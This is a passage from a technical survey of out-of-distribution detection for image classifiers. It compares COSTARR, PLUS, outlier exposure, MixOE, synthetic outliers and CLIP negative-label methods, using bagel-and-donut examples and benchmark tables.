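The earlier donut example shows the effect of the hidden features. Suppose each feature is 10 when present, and the weights for "bagel" are 0.4 for a ring shape, 0.3 for browned dough, 0.1 for a rounded surface, 0.1 for a hard crust and 0 for sprinkles. If logits run from 0 to 10 and the average bagel has every feature except sprinkles, the scores are:

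| | Logit | Similarity to the bagel average | COSTARR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 9 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Plain donut | 8 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Donut with sprinkles | 8 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

Sprinkles leave the logit unchanged but lower the score, because the list in step 3 includes the unweighted features.

To illustrate the method, Rabinowitz and colleagues took one ImageNet class and compared 40 of its images with the NINCO images that a large vision transformer, Hiera-H, most confidently assigned to it. The average logit was 8.96 for the class's own images and 8.14 for the unseen objects, while the average COSTARR scores were 0.647 and 0.369. The gap in COSTARR scores is proportionally much larger, but averages don't show how much the two groups overlap, and the example covers only one class.

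AUROC over all of NINCO measures the overlap directly. PostMax, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, divides the highest logit by the length of the feature vector.

| AUROC on NINCO, % | MSP | Highest logit | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.8 | 72.9 | 72.2 | 81.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 79.9 | 76.5 | 81.7 | 86.3 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 83.1 | 82.0 | 86.4 | 87.5 |
| ViT-H | 82.8 | 78.6 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
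| Hiera-H | 83.5 | 78.6 | 87.2 | 90.7 |

COSTARR gains 4 to 7 points over MSP on every network. But Rabinowitz and colleagues didn't test any Mahalanobis scores on NINCO, so it is unclear how much COSTARR improves on the normalised or relative Mahalanobis distance.

They also tested the parts of the score separately. The figures below use a measure that is stricter than AUROC because it counts an accepted image of a trained class only if the predicted label is correct.

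| Area under the open-set classification curve on NINCO, % | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 66.4 | 75.4 | 76.0 |
| Similarity after weighting only | 36.5 | 77.2 | 80.7 |
| Similarity before weighting only | 68.1 | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| Both similarities | 69.0 | 77.5 | 80.9 |
| Full COSTARR score | 69.9 | 78.2 | 81.2 |

Rabinowitz and colleagues interpret these results as supporting the attenuation hypothesis, since the full score is best on all three networks. But on the two larger networks, the weighted products alone do almost as well as the unweighted features. If small weights were the main reason unseen objects go undetected, the products should do clearly worse. The problem may come more from adding the products into a single logit, since a very strong ring shape can then make up for missing dough. Comparing each product with its average for bagels avoids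 this.

The ResNet-50 results fit the hypothesis better, because the weighted products do much worse than the unweighted features. But these partial versions choose the label by similarity instead of by logit, so wrong labels may explain some of the drop.

When the classifier mislabels a real bagel as a pretzel, COSTARR compares the bagel with the average pretzel and is more likely to reject it. This is an inherent drawback, but Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that it can be useful because the label was wrong anyway.

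### Sixteen directions for each class

COSTARR compares an image with a class average but does not account for how much members of the class normally vary. Mahalanobis distance does, but it assumes that every class varies in the same way. Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class is difficult because each matrix has 295,296 distinct values in a network with 768 features, and a class may have only a few hundred training images.

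Shin and Kim avoid this with PLUS, which describes each class in 16 directions, so each class's covariance matrix needs only 136 numbers. They find the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a feature vector by adding up a few directions from a long list. Their list has 6,144 entries, called neurons, and at most 32 are active for any image.

For each class, they choose the 16 neurons that are most active on average over its training images. These stay fixed for the class, because two images of the same class share only a small fraction of their active neurons. They then convert the 16 directions into perpendicular axes and measure each image's position q(x) along them, using features normalised as in Mahalanobis++. For the predicted class c, the new signal is

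z(x) = (q(x) − m_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (q(x) − m_c)

where m_c and S_c are the mean and covariance of that class alone. A large z means that the image is an unusual member of its predicted class.

Using few directions makes a small deviation easier to detect. In the earlier example of a donut that differed from bagels in a single feature, cutting the number of features from 1,000 to 16 would raise AUROC from 60% to about 93%. But this only works if the difference lies within the chosen directions. Shin and Kim choose directions in which the class is active, and z discards everything outside them. For bagels, the directions might include the crust but probably not sprinkles.

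PLUS therefore adds z to an existing detection score instead of replacing it. Both are put on the same scale using correctly classified images from the trained classes, with higher values meaning less familiar:

Combined score(x) = existing score(x) + 0.5 × z(x)

Shin and Kim fixed the weight at 0.5 in advance and used it for all 18 detectors and seven networks. AUROC on near-OOD images rose in all 126 combinations. The table shows the results for five of the detectors on two networks.

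| Near-OOD AUROC, % | ViT-B/16, alone | ViT-B/16, with PLUS | ResNet-50, alone | ResNet-50, with PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.5 | 78.1 | 76.0 | 79.3 |
| Energy | 62.4 | 73.3 | 75.9 | 80.7 |
| ASH | 53.2 | 70.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.0 | 81.5 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9 | 81.1 | 74.7 | 78.2 |

Detectors that were doing badly gain the most. ASH gains 17 points on the transformer but still does worse there than MSP alone, while the two Mahalanobis scores gain less than two points.

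Combining any two detectors often helps, so Shin and Kim checked whether adding another existing score would help as much as adding z. On ViT-B/16, adding z raised near-OOD AUROC by 6.5 points on average, compared with 3.9 for adding one of six strong detectors. On ResNet-50, the gains were 4.8 and 1.9. Adding z to pairs of detectors that were already combined raised AUROC in all 714 cases.

The improvement depends on which directions are chosen. With 16 random directions, adding z to Mahalanobis++ slightly lowered its AUROC, from 79.9% to 79.6% on ViT-B/16 and from 74.7% to 74.5% on ResNet-50. Sixteen random neurons from the autoencoder gave no real improvement either. Separate covariance matrices also matter, especially on ResNet-50, where the chosen directions with one shared matrix reached 74.8%, compared with 78.2% for the full method.

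The sparse autoencoder itself is less important. Principal component analysis, applied to each class separately, matched the autoencoder's average AUROC of 79.7% across the seven networks. It did better than the autoencoder on five of them, but 1.5 points worse on ResNet-50. Shin and Kim prefer the autoencoder because it is never more than a point behind the best alternative.

PLUS slightly weakens some detectors on far-OOD images. Of 378 combinations of detector, network and far-OOD test set, 321 improved and no loss exceeded about 1.8 points. Most of the losses were on textures, where half of the detectors got worse on ViT-B/16. With Mahalanobis++ on that network, average far-OOD AUROC fell from 93.3% to 92.3%. A developer who expects mostly unrelated images might choose a smaller weight, since 0.25 keeps most of the near-OOD gain with smaller far-OOD losses.

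### Sparse autoencoders as explanations

Shin and Kim use the autoencoder only to find directions and do not claim that its neurons correspond to things a person would recognise. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the neurons both to detect unseen objects and to explain the result.

SAID, a method by Karmacharya and colleagues, trains a separate sparse autoencoder on each of several classifier layers. It computes the cosine similarity at each layer between the image's neuron activations and the average activations for the predicted class, then averages the similarities over the layers. To name a neuron, they gave GPT-5.5 the training images that activated it most and asked for a short description. Examples include "white and brown dogs" and "spiders on a spider web".

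| AUROC, % | SSB-hard | NINCO | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, relative Mahalanobis | 72.6 | 87.2 | 89.3 |
| ViT-B/16, SAID | 72.6 | 87.3 | 95.3 |
| ResNet-50, relative Mahalanobis | 71.1 | 81.9 | 86.1 |
| ResNet-50, SAID | 64.3 | 78.4 | 97.6 |

SAID is much better than relative Mahalanobis distance on textures, but on the two near-OOD sets it only matches that method with the transformer and does worse with ResNet-50. The results for individual layers help explain the difference. Earlier layers separated textures from the trained classes better than the final layer did, while the final layer separated NINCO best. This gives little reason to expect earlier layers to preserve a clear difference between lookalikes that the final features have lost, although adding the earlier layers improved the average score on every test set.

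Karmacharya and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 whether the names of the most active neurons fitted each image. The names fitted images of trained classes more often than other images, particularly at later layers. But the neuron name "ring-shaped bread" would fit a donut quite well. The name could help a person understand why the detector accepted the donut, but its good fit would not be a reason to reject it.

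Shin and Kim found that related classes also share many neurons. On ViT-B/16, a class and its nearest neighbour in feature space had roughly 7 of their 16 characteristic neurons in common, while two random classes shared almost none. An unseen relative of a trained class will probably activate many of the same neurons too, so the detector must rely on smaller differences in how strongly those neurons respond.

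### How far the new scores have come

With the best combination of detector and PLUS for each network, near-OOD AUROC is still around 80% on most networks, ranging from 75.2% on ResNet-18 to 85.0% on ConvNeXt-B. On ViT-B/16, relative Mahalanobis distance, a method from 2021, already reaches 80.0%, and the best combination with PLUS raises this to 81.5%. The detector's FPR@95 falls only from 65.7% to 63.2%, so it still accepts most near-OOD images.

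SSB-hard lowers these averages because its contamination limits even a perfect detector to about 79%. On ViT-B/16, relative Mahalanobis distance with PLUS reaches 74.9% on SSB-hard and 88.0% on the clean NINCO images.

Contamination also makes the gain harder to interpret. Adding PLUS to relative Mahalanobis distance raises AUROC by 2.2 points on SSB-hard but by only 0.8 on NINCO. With Mahalanobis++, the gains are 2.0 and 0.4. Some of the improvement on SSB-hard may therefore come from rejecting unusual pictures of trained classes, which is not what the detector is for. MSP gains about 4.5 points on both sets, so PLUS helps a weak score more clearly than a strong one.

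These scores probably do not use all the information in the features. Shin and Kim's best result on NINCO with a ResNet-50 is 84.9%, well below the 93.6% that Long and colleagues' linear classifier reached with labelled examples, though differences in photographic style may have helped the linear classifier. PLUS selects its directions using only the trained class, and the most typical features of a bagel are often ones that a donut shares. If the features do not preserve a difference between the two classes, no choice of directions can recover it.

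## Training with stand-ins for the missing class

If a network's features don't preserve the difference between a bagel and a donut, more training could add it, but that training requires suitable examples. A developer without photographs of donuts can use other images from outside the trained classes as stand-ins, called outliers. Outlier exposure, proposed by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich in 2018, trains the network to label its trained classes as usual and to give uncertain predictions for the outliers.

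### What outliers teach a network

For trained-class images x with correct labels y, and outliers x′, the training loss is

L = mean[−log p_y(x)] + β · mean[−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)]

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is lowest when the network gives each of its K classes the same probability, 1/K, and β sets its weight. The toy classifier of bagels, pretzels and burritos gave a donut probabilities of 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%. If that donut were used as an outlier in training, the second term would be 3.35. Its minimum is log 3, or 1.10, so training would push the three probabilities closer together.

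The slope of the second term with respect to the weight of feature j in class c shows which weights change:

β · (p_c − 1/K) · f_j(x′)

In the earlier sprinkles example, training never changed the sprinkles weight. If an outlier has sprinkles and the network gives it 98% for "bagel", the slope of the loss with respect to the sprinkles weight for "bagel" is 0.65 × β × the strength of the feature. Training then lowers that weight, so a donut with sprinkles gets a lower "bagel" score.

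If the outliers are bicycles, gravel and lighthouses, the sprinkles feature is zero in all of them, so training on them doesn't change its weight. A tyre lowers the weight that "bagel" gives to a ring shape, but every real bagel raises it again. Training on unrelated images therefore mostly makes the network less confident in response to features that a donut doesn't have.

### Mixing outliers with trained classes

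Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (*Mixture Outlier Exposure*, 2021) measured this limit on four collections of similar classes. They trained networks on some classes from each collection and held out others: 90 and 12 for aircraft, 150 and 46 for cars, 150 and 50 for butterflies, and 200 and 55 for North American birds. They repeated each test with three random choices of held-out classes.

The outliers came from WebVision, a set of web photographs found by searching for the names of ImageNet classes. Zhang and colleagues first removed 491,000 images related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds, so that the outliers would contain no information about the test. The results therefore show the effect of training with unrelated images. A developer building a bird classifier need not be so strict and could well use photographs of other birds.

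Their method, MixOE, blends each outlier with a trained-class image. It draws a random share λ between 0 and 1 and computes

mixed image = λ · x_in + (1 − λ) · x_out

target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class)

The target confidence is then λ + (1 − λ)/K, which falls linearly as the outlier's share of the image grows. With 200 bird species, the target is 70.2% for a picture that is 70% sparrow, 30.4% for one that is 30% sparrow, and 0.5% for a pure outlier. Ordinary outlier exposure is the special case in which λ is always 0. A second version of MixOE pastes a rectangle of one image into the other instead of blending them.

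The table gives FPR@95 for MSP after each kind of training, averaged over the three repetitions. For the bird network, "other datasets" means all the aircraft, cars and butterflies. The MixOE figures are for the cut-and-paste version.

| FPR@95, % | Held-out classes: ordinary training | Outlier exposure | MixOE | Other datasets: ordinary training | Outlier exposure | MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
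| Aircraft | 78.6 | 79.9 | 70.5 | 28.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Cars | 43.9 | 47.5 | 31.1 | 12.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Butterflies | 67.2 | 69.0 | 59.8 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Birds | 77.6 | 78.6 | 73.3 | 31.3 | 2.0 | 8.1 |

Outlier exposure nearly eliminated the errors on other datasets in three of the four tests, although its outliers included no aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds. But it slightly increased the errors on held-out classes in all four. A plot of the network's features suggests why. Images from the other datasets lay in a fairly compact region that the outliers surrounded. The held-out classes spread over a much wider area, often inside the clusters of trained classes, where there were hardly any outliers.

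MixOE reduced errors on held-out classes by 4 to 13 points. It also raised accuracy on trained classes by 1.1 points on average, while ordinary outlier exposure lowered it by 0.3. Still, the bird network accepted almost three quarters of the birds it should have rejected.

### Whether a blend resembles a new species

A blend of a sparrow and a guitar does not look like another species of sparrow. It shows the familiar sparrow, only fainter, with a guitar behind it. A new species is a complete, sharp bird that may differ only in the stripe on its crown. Suppose a network has three features, and that they blend in the same proportion as the pixels, which is only roughly true of real networks:

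| Image | Sparrow shape | Crown stripe | Guitar strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained sparrow | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guitar | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blend, 70% sparrow | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| New sparrow species | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network can reach the target confidence for the blend in two ways. It can become less confident when it detects strings, which doesn't help with the new species, or when the sparrow's usual features are weak, which does help because the new species has no crown stripe. If the new species had every feature the network uses, no blend would resemble it. MixOE should therefore help most with unseen classes that lack some familiar feature, which Dietterich and Guyer think are already the easiest to detect.

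Part of the improvement may not come from the outliers. When Zhang and colleagues blended only trained-class images with each other, detection of held-out classes also improved, though by less. Blending gives the network more varied training images, and Vaze and colleagues had found that better training in general improves detection.

The correct training target for a blended image is also not obvious. Zhao, Cao and Lin (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data*, mix images of several trained classes and train the network to treat the result as belonging to none of them. Their method would treat a blend that is mostly sparrow as "not a sparrow", while MixOE would treat it as mostly a sparrow.

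Even for a pure outlier, equal probabilities may be the wrong target. If the outlier is a donut, for example, "bagel" is a better guess than "fire engine". *AOE* (2026) argues that equal targets soften the network's predictions too much, and replaces them with a softened version of the network's own prediction.

### Removing style and background

A different approach changes what the features contain. In *Dual Feature Decoupling for Fine-Grained OOD Detection*, Li, Huang and Guan (2026) argue that similar classes share lighting, colour, texture and background, which hide the small details that distinguish them. Their network, DFDNet, adds two components to suppress these shared properties.

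The first combines two ways of rescaling the features inside the network, one based on a whole batch of images and one on each image alone. Rescaling each image alone removes much of its overall look but can also remove differences between classes, so the network learns how much of each kind of rescaling to use. A Fourier transform then splits the features into amplitude, which mostly reflects style, and phase, which mostly reflects how the content is arranged. The network learns how much to reduce the amplitude.

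The other addition rebuilds the photograph from the features. A heat map marks the region the classifier relied on to choose its label. Training rewards the network for rebuilding that region accurately and the background badly, so that the features keep details of the bird and lose the leaves behind it.

Li, Huang and Guan used the same four collections and the same outliers as Zhang and colleagues. The table shows the errors on held-out classes.

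| FPR@95, % | Ordinary training | DFDNet | MixOE | DFDNet with MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.6 | 75.3 | 70.5 | 69.4 |
| Cars | 43.9 | 45.8 | 31.1 | 29.7 |
| Butterflies | 67.2 | 69.0 | 59.8 | 58.5 |
| Birds | 77.6 | 74.7 | 73.3 | 69.2 |

When trained without outliers, DFDNet improved results on aircraft and birds but slightly worsened them on cars and butterflies. Adding DFDNet to MixOE reduced the error by about 1 point on three collections and 4 on birds, although AUROC fell slightly on aircraft and butterflies. Five years after MixOE, the combination still accepted more than two thirds of the unseen aircraft and birds.

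Tests of the network's separate parts on birds suggest that most of them help with dissimilar images. Using both kinds of rescaling alone gave an error of 74.5% on held-out species, about the same as the full network's 74.7%. Adding the remaining parts reduced the error on other datasets from 26.7% to 18.6%. The premise may also be wrong for some lookalikes, because a network that suppresses colour could lose evidence it needs. Colour often distinguishes two birds, and pink icing is the clearest sign that a donut is not a bagel.

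### A few pictures of the real thing

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested how much a developer gains from having pictures of the unseen classes. They fine-tuned a large transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, on CIFAR-100 and used the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the unseen ones. Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 96.2%, compared with about 85% for the best earlier method. Fort and colleagues also tried the task themselves and reached roughly 96%. The CIFAR-10 classes were not entirely unseen, since ImageNet-21K contains cats, dogs and trucks.

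They then kept the features fixed and trained a new last layer with 110 outputs, one for each trained class and one for each unseen class. The detection score is the total probability of the 100 trained classes:

Score(x) = Σ_{c = 1…100} p_c

Unlike the original last layer, this one lets a picture of a cat lower the score by giving its probability to "cat".

| Labelled pictures per unseen class | AUROC, % |
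|---|---|
| None (Mahalanobis distance) | 96.2 |
| 1 | 98.7 |
| 10 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 99.7 |

One picture per class, ten in all, removed about two thirds of the remaining shortfall. A simple last layer cannot learn much about cats from one picture, so the features must already have distinguished cats from the trained classes. The pictures mainly helped the detector find that distinction, in much the same way that Li and colleagues used unseen images to choose directions in their oracle tests. When Fort and colleagues skipped the training on CIFAR-100, one picture per class gave only 88.7%, so a few examples are most useful when the features already separate the classes well.

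But the example pictures came from the same ten classes as the test pictures, so the experiment measures how much it helps to know exactly what to reject. Fort and colleagues ran a similar test on DNA, with bacteria discovered before 2011 as the trained classes and bacteria discovered after 2016 as the unseen ones. A few examples of the unseen bacteria, which nobody training a classifier in 2011 could have had, raised AUROC from 76.7% to 88.5%.

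The method is more realistic for repeated mistakes. Once a classifier has labeled a few donuts as bagels, a bakery can photograph the donuts and add the pictures to the training data. Fort and colleagues suggest this for systems that developers regularly retrain. They also tried giving a vision-language model only the names of the unseen classes, which requires no pictures, but developers must still know what might appear.

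### An "other" class

A developer who can't list the unseen classes might train one extra class, "other", on whatever outside images are available. Bendale and Boult had objected that no collection could cover every unknown object. Li and colleagues measured how well such a class generalizes beyond its examples. They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", then tested it on the remaining 96 classes.

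The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the trained classes. It had learned to separate porcupines from cups and skyscrapers. Fur would be enough to tell those apart, and hamsters have fur too. A bakery's classifier would fail on donuts in the same way if its "other" class were filled with cutlery and napkins, because a donut has far more in common with a bagel than with a fork.

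Two trained classes are an extreme case. A network trained on a hundred kinds of small mammal would have to learn much more than fur, and its "other" class might then catch a wider range of unseen objects. Li and colleagues also used a language model to judge similarity from the class names, and by that measure "mouse" may be close to "keyboard" because the word also means a computer device.

They conclude that the examples of "other" must represent what the classifier will meet, a requirement that is often unrealistic. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for plant diseases, similarly treats an explicit extra class as a kind of upper bound, reachable only when the developer knows the outliers in advance and has labelled them.

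### The cost for unusual pictures of trained classes

Training a network to be uncertain can also worsen its performance on images it should accept. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure, then tested both on pictures of the same ten classes with covariate shift. Some of these pictures came from other collections, and others had added blur, fog, snow or noise.

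Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these pictures by over 10%. It improved detection on most of the unseen datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. A bakery classifier trained this way might reject more scooters and spoons but mislabel more bagels photographed through a steamed-up lens.

The loss in accuracy probably depends on how the classifier is trained. Zhang and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, but they measured this on ordinary test pictures. They also started with finished classifiers, trained them for only ten more passes through the data, and chose settings that protected accuracy. They did not test accuracy under covariate shift, so MixOE's gain in accuracy does not show that it avoids this problem.

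### Making outliers that are near

If real lookalikes are unavailable, a developer can try to make artificial ones. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, create feature vectors instead of pictures. For each trained class they start at the class mean μ and move a distance α in a direction v in which members of the class hardly vary:

z = μ + αv

α is set so that the artificial outlier z has a Mahalanobis distance between the 95th and 99th percentiles for real images of the class. The outlier is then more unusual than most bagels, but not so unusual that the network learns nothing from it. Training pushes the energy scores of these outliers away from those of real images.

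In a test with ten trained dog breeds and five similar unseen ones, such as golden retrievers and Labradors, this raised AUROC from 88.4% to 99.6%. However, an older method that draws outliers from the edges of a bell curve reached 99.3%, and the test had only 100 images of trained breeds. In a harder test on photographs of the retina, AUROC rose from 69.7% to 79.2%. The trained classes were five stages of diabetic eye disease, and the unseen images showed other conditions, such as glaucoma.

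The method assumes that unseen classes differ in directions where trained classes vary little. This may not hold for every network, because in Ren and colleagues' CIFAR test, the unseen images stood out only in the directions of greatest variation.

Other methods make actual pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes the features of trained-class images closest to a boundary between classes, pushes them across it, and uses the generator to turn the results into pictures. This should produce objects between two trained classes, like the fox between cats and dogs. A donut lies well inside the bagel region, which this method doesn't sample.

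*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes gradually repainting photographs of trained classes, guided by the classifier's energy score, until they score close to the detector's threshold. The most dangerous lookalikes score well above the threshold, so a search that stops there may miss them too. *GOOD* (2025), which also uses a classifier to guide a diffusion model, acknowledges a further limit, that the outliers can only be as varied as the images the generator has learned to produce.

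The largest recent gain came from real outliers. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a network together with two small sets of directions in its feature space. One set should be good at rebuilding the features of trained-class images, and the other at rebuilding those of outliers. The score is the difference between the two rebuilding errors:

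Score(x) = error with the outlier directions − error with the trained-class directions

On ImageNet-1K, this method, RecOE, had an FPR@95 of 41.2% on near-OOD images, compared with 63.3% for the best earlier method tested and 71.2% for Mahalanobis++. On far-OOD images, Mahalanobis++ was better, at 27.9% against RecOE's 31.5%. The same paper also tested MixOE on ImageNet-1K, with plants, scenes and textures as the unseen images. MixOE did worse than ordinary outlier exposure (70.1% against 61.9%), so it may help only on narrow collections such as birds and cars.

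RecOE's near-OOD result is hard to interpret because the outliers came from ImageNet-21K, which also contains the classes of SSB-hard and most of those in NINCO. A network trained on those outliers may have seen other pictures of the classes it has to reject in such test sets, as in Fort and colleagues' experiment. Shen and colleagues also tried a stricter split, with 100 ImageNet-1K classes as the trained classes and 800 others as outliers. There, RecOE had a better FPR@95 than ordinary outlier exposure (63.6% against 69.2%) but a worse AUROC (80.8% against 85.8%).

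## Naming the missing class with a vision-language model

A vision-language model measures how well a photograph matches any given text. A developer who has no photographs of donuts can therefore add the word "donut" to the possible answers, and the model can choose it over "bagel" without further training, but it is hard to know which names to add.

### Matching photographs with class names

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet. One of its two networks turns an image into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Training pushed the vectors for an image and its caption to point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well the image and phrase match, and is typically around 0.3 for a matching pair and 0.1 for a mismatched one.

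To classify photographs with CLIP, a developer puts each class name into a phrase such as "this is a photo of a bagel" and picks the name whose phrase has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph. CLIP needs no training on the developer's list, so a "trained class" here means a class on the list. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) also define unseen classes by the list, not by what CLIP saw in training.

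Their detection score, maximum concept matching or MCM, applies softmax to the cosines s_i:

MCM(x) = max_i exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

The temperature τ controls how much small differences in cosine similarity affect the score. Suppose an image of a donut has a cosine similarity of 0.29 with "bagel", 0.22 with "pretzel" and 0.20 with "burrito". At a temperature of 0.01, its MCM score is 0.999. The unseen donut again gets a confident "bagel" label, because the score compares the listed names only with each other.

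Ming and colleagues found that images of unseen classes tend to match all the listed names about equally well, so they get low scores. That may be true of an image of a tree compared with a list of bird names, but an image of a donut matches "bagel" much better than the other listed names.

With 200 bird species on the list, MCM accepted an average of 7.1% of images of plants, scenes and textures. With only half of those species listed, it accepted 83.6% of images of the other half. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried eight vision-language models on Fi-ImageNet-1k, the test set of images that human labellers had mistaken for trained classes, with seven scores that use only the listed names. Each model's best score had an FPR@95 between 71.8% and 87.0%, somewhat worse than the 64.4% to 80.2% of ordinary classifiers.

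### Adding names that are not on the list

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add negative labels, which are names outside the list. Their score, NegLabel, is the share of the total similarity that goes to the trained names:

NegLabel(x) = Σ_trained exp(s_i / τ) / [Σ_trained exp(s_i / τ) + Σ_negative exp(s_j / τ)]

τ is set to 0.01, so a cosine of 0.29 becomes e²⁹. For simplicity, suppose "bagel" is the only trained name, and the donut image has a cosine of 0.20 with the negative label "glacier" and 0.32 with "donut".

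| Negative labels | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| glacier | e²⁹ / (e²⁹ + e²⁰) | 0.9999 |
| glacier, donut | e²⁹ / (e²⁹ + e²⁰ + e³²) | 0.047 |

The photograph and the model are the same in both rows. One extra word turns a confident acceptance into a clear rejection.

The numerator adds up the scores for all the trained names, whereas MCM uses only the best match. This avoids rejecting an image just because several trained labels are plausible. A husky that matches both "husky" and "malamute" keeps a high score because both are trained classes and both count toward the sum.

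Jiang and colleagues took their negative labels from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, keeping the 10,000 least similar to the trained names. With the ImageNet-1K classes as the trained names, the average FPR@95 on plants, scenes and textures fell from 43.9% with MCM to 25.4%, and on plants alone from 32.2% to 1.9%. The extra comparisons take about a millisecond per image.

### Why remote names miss close relatives

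Their explanation of these gains also shows why the method is weaker on lookalikes. They consider a simplified detector that counts how many negative labels an image matches. If an image matches each of M independent labels with probability p, the count has mean Mp and standard deviation √(Mp(1 − p)).

Using more negative labels can make unseen classes easier to detect, even when each label is only weak evidence. Suppose images of trained classes match 1% of the negative labels and images of unseen classes match 1.5%. With 1,000 labels, the average counts are 10 and 15, and a threshold that accepts 95% of trained-class images also accepts about half of the unseen-class images. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 150, and a threshold set the same way accepts fewer than 1% of the unseen-class images.

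But a donut matches "glacier", "trombone" and "parliament" no better than a bagel does. If both match 1% of the remote labels, the detector accepts 95% of donuts, no matter how many such labels it has. Only labels that fit donuts better than bagels can help, and the selection method tends to remove those labels.

For each candidate word, the method ignores the most similar 5% of the trained names and uses the next most similar one. A word close to only a few trained names can therefore still be kept. But ImageNet-1K has hundreds of animal classes, so "fur seal" is probably similar to far more than the 50 names that the method ignores, and would rank low.

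Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, give the example of "waffle", which is not an ImageNet-1K class, although "waffle iron" is. The selection had discarded "waffle" as too similar to a trained name, so CLIP labelled a picture of a waffle "waffle iron" and the detector accepted it.

Close names help reject lookalikes, but they also draw similarity away from real members of the trained class, which is a reason to discard them. In another of the paper's examples, a photograph showed a coho salmon, which is a trained class. CLIP matched it better with the negative label "chum salmon", a related fish, and the detector rejected it.

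Jiang and colleagues limit such false matches by splitting the negative labels into 100 groups, computing a score for each group and averaging the scores. This also weakens the effect of the label that correctly names the object. Suppose the donut has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with 9,999 remote labels and 0.32 with "donut". Without groups, its score is 0.04. With groups, "donut" affects only one of the 100 scores, and the average is 0.98.

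A larger dictionary does not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues found that the average error on the same plants, scenes and textures rose from 25.4% to 32.1% when they replaced a dictionary of 70,000 words with one of 319,000. They attribute the increase to rare words, which few images match, and to synonyms, which add little new information.

Invented labels that combine an adjective with a broad noun, such as "white creature" or "valuable item", worked better, cutting the average error to 17.5%. On ImageNet-O, a set of unseen objects that a ResNet-50 had confidently mislabelled, the error fell less, from 56.7% to 51.5%. A label like "round item" fits a donut and a bagel equally well.

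### Asking a language model for lookalikes

A language model can suggest names that a dictionary search would discard. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) use one for this in EOE, the method they present in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. EOE scores an image by taking the highest probability among the trained names and subtracting a quarter of the highest probability among the suggested ones.

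EOE has three prompts for a language model. The far-OOD prompt is meant to produce things that look like the broad categories on the class list but are unrelated to them. The near-OOD prompt is meant to produce things that look like a trained class but come from a different domain. For "bagel", the model might return "rubber ring" but not "donut". The fine-grained prompt includes the whole class list and is meant to produce other members of the same category, such as bird species missing from a list of birds.

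The names the language model generates can be useful even when they are wrong. In one test, it generated "submarine", and CLIP matched images of steam locomotives to that name more strongly than to any trained name, so the detector rejected them. This works only if the wrong name fits the object better than any trained name does, which is less likely when the object is a donut and "bagel" is a trained name.

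Cao and colleagues tested the fine-grained prompt on four collections, treating half the classes in each as trained and the rest as unseen. The last column shows the result when they supplied the correct names of the unseen classes.

| FPR@95, % | MCM | EOE | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 83.6 | 74.7 | 61.2 |
| Cars | 84.0 | 76.8 | 58.3 |
| Food | 43.4 | 38.0 | 11.3 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 63.9 | 52.6 | 29.2 |

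EOE improves on MCM by 5 to 11 points in every collection. Some of this gain may come from the different score rather than the extra names. On cars, for example, using the highest cosine with a trained name, without any extra names, gave an error of 72.2%, lower than EOE's.

Even with every correct name available, CLIP accepted most of the unseen birds and cars. It did much better on food, which is encouraging for the donut.

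For each of the 1,000 classes, Rozumnyi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for 20 names of things that people could easily confuse with it in a photograph. They asked for sibling species or breeds at the same level of detail, such as "Dutch shepherd" for "German shepherd", and for objects that look similar, such as "ticket kiosk" for "cash machine". After removing names and synonyms of trained classes, they had about 19,600 generated siblings. *NegAS*, a 2026 method for finding individual objects in a picture, also uses a language model to generate negative labels from the names of the trained classes.

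### The value of the right names

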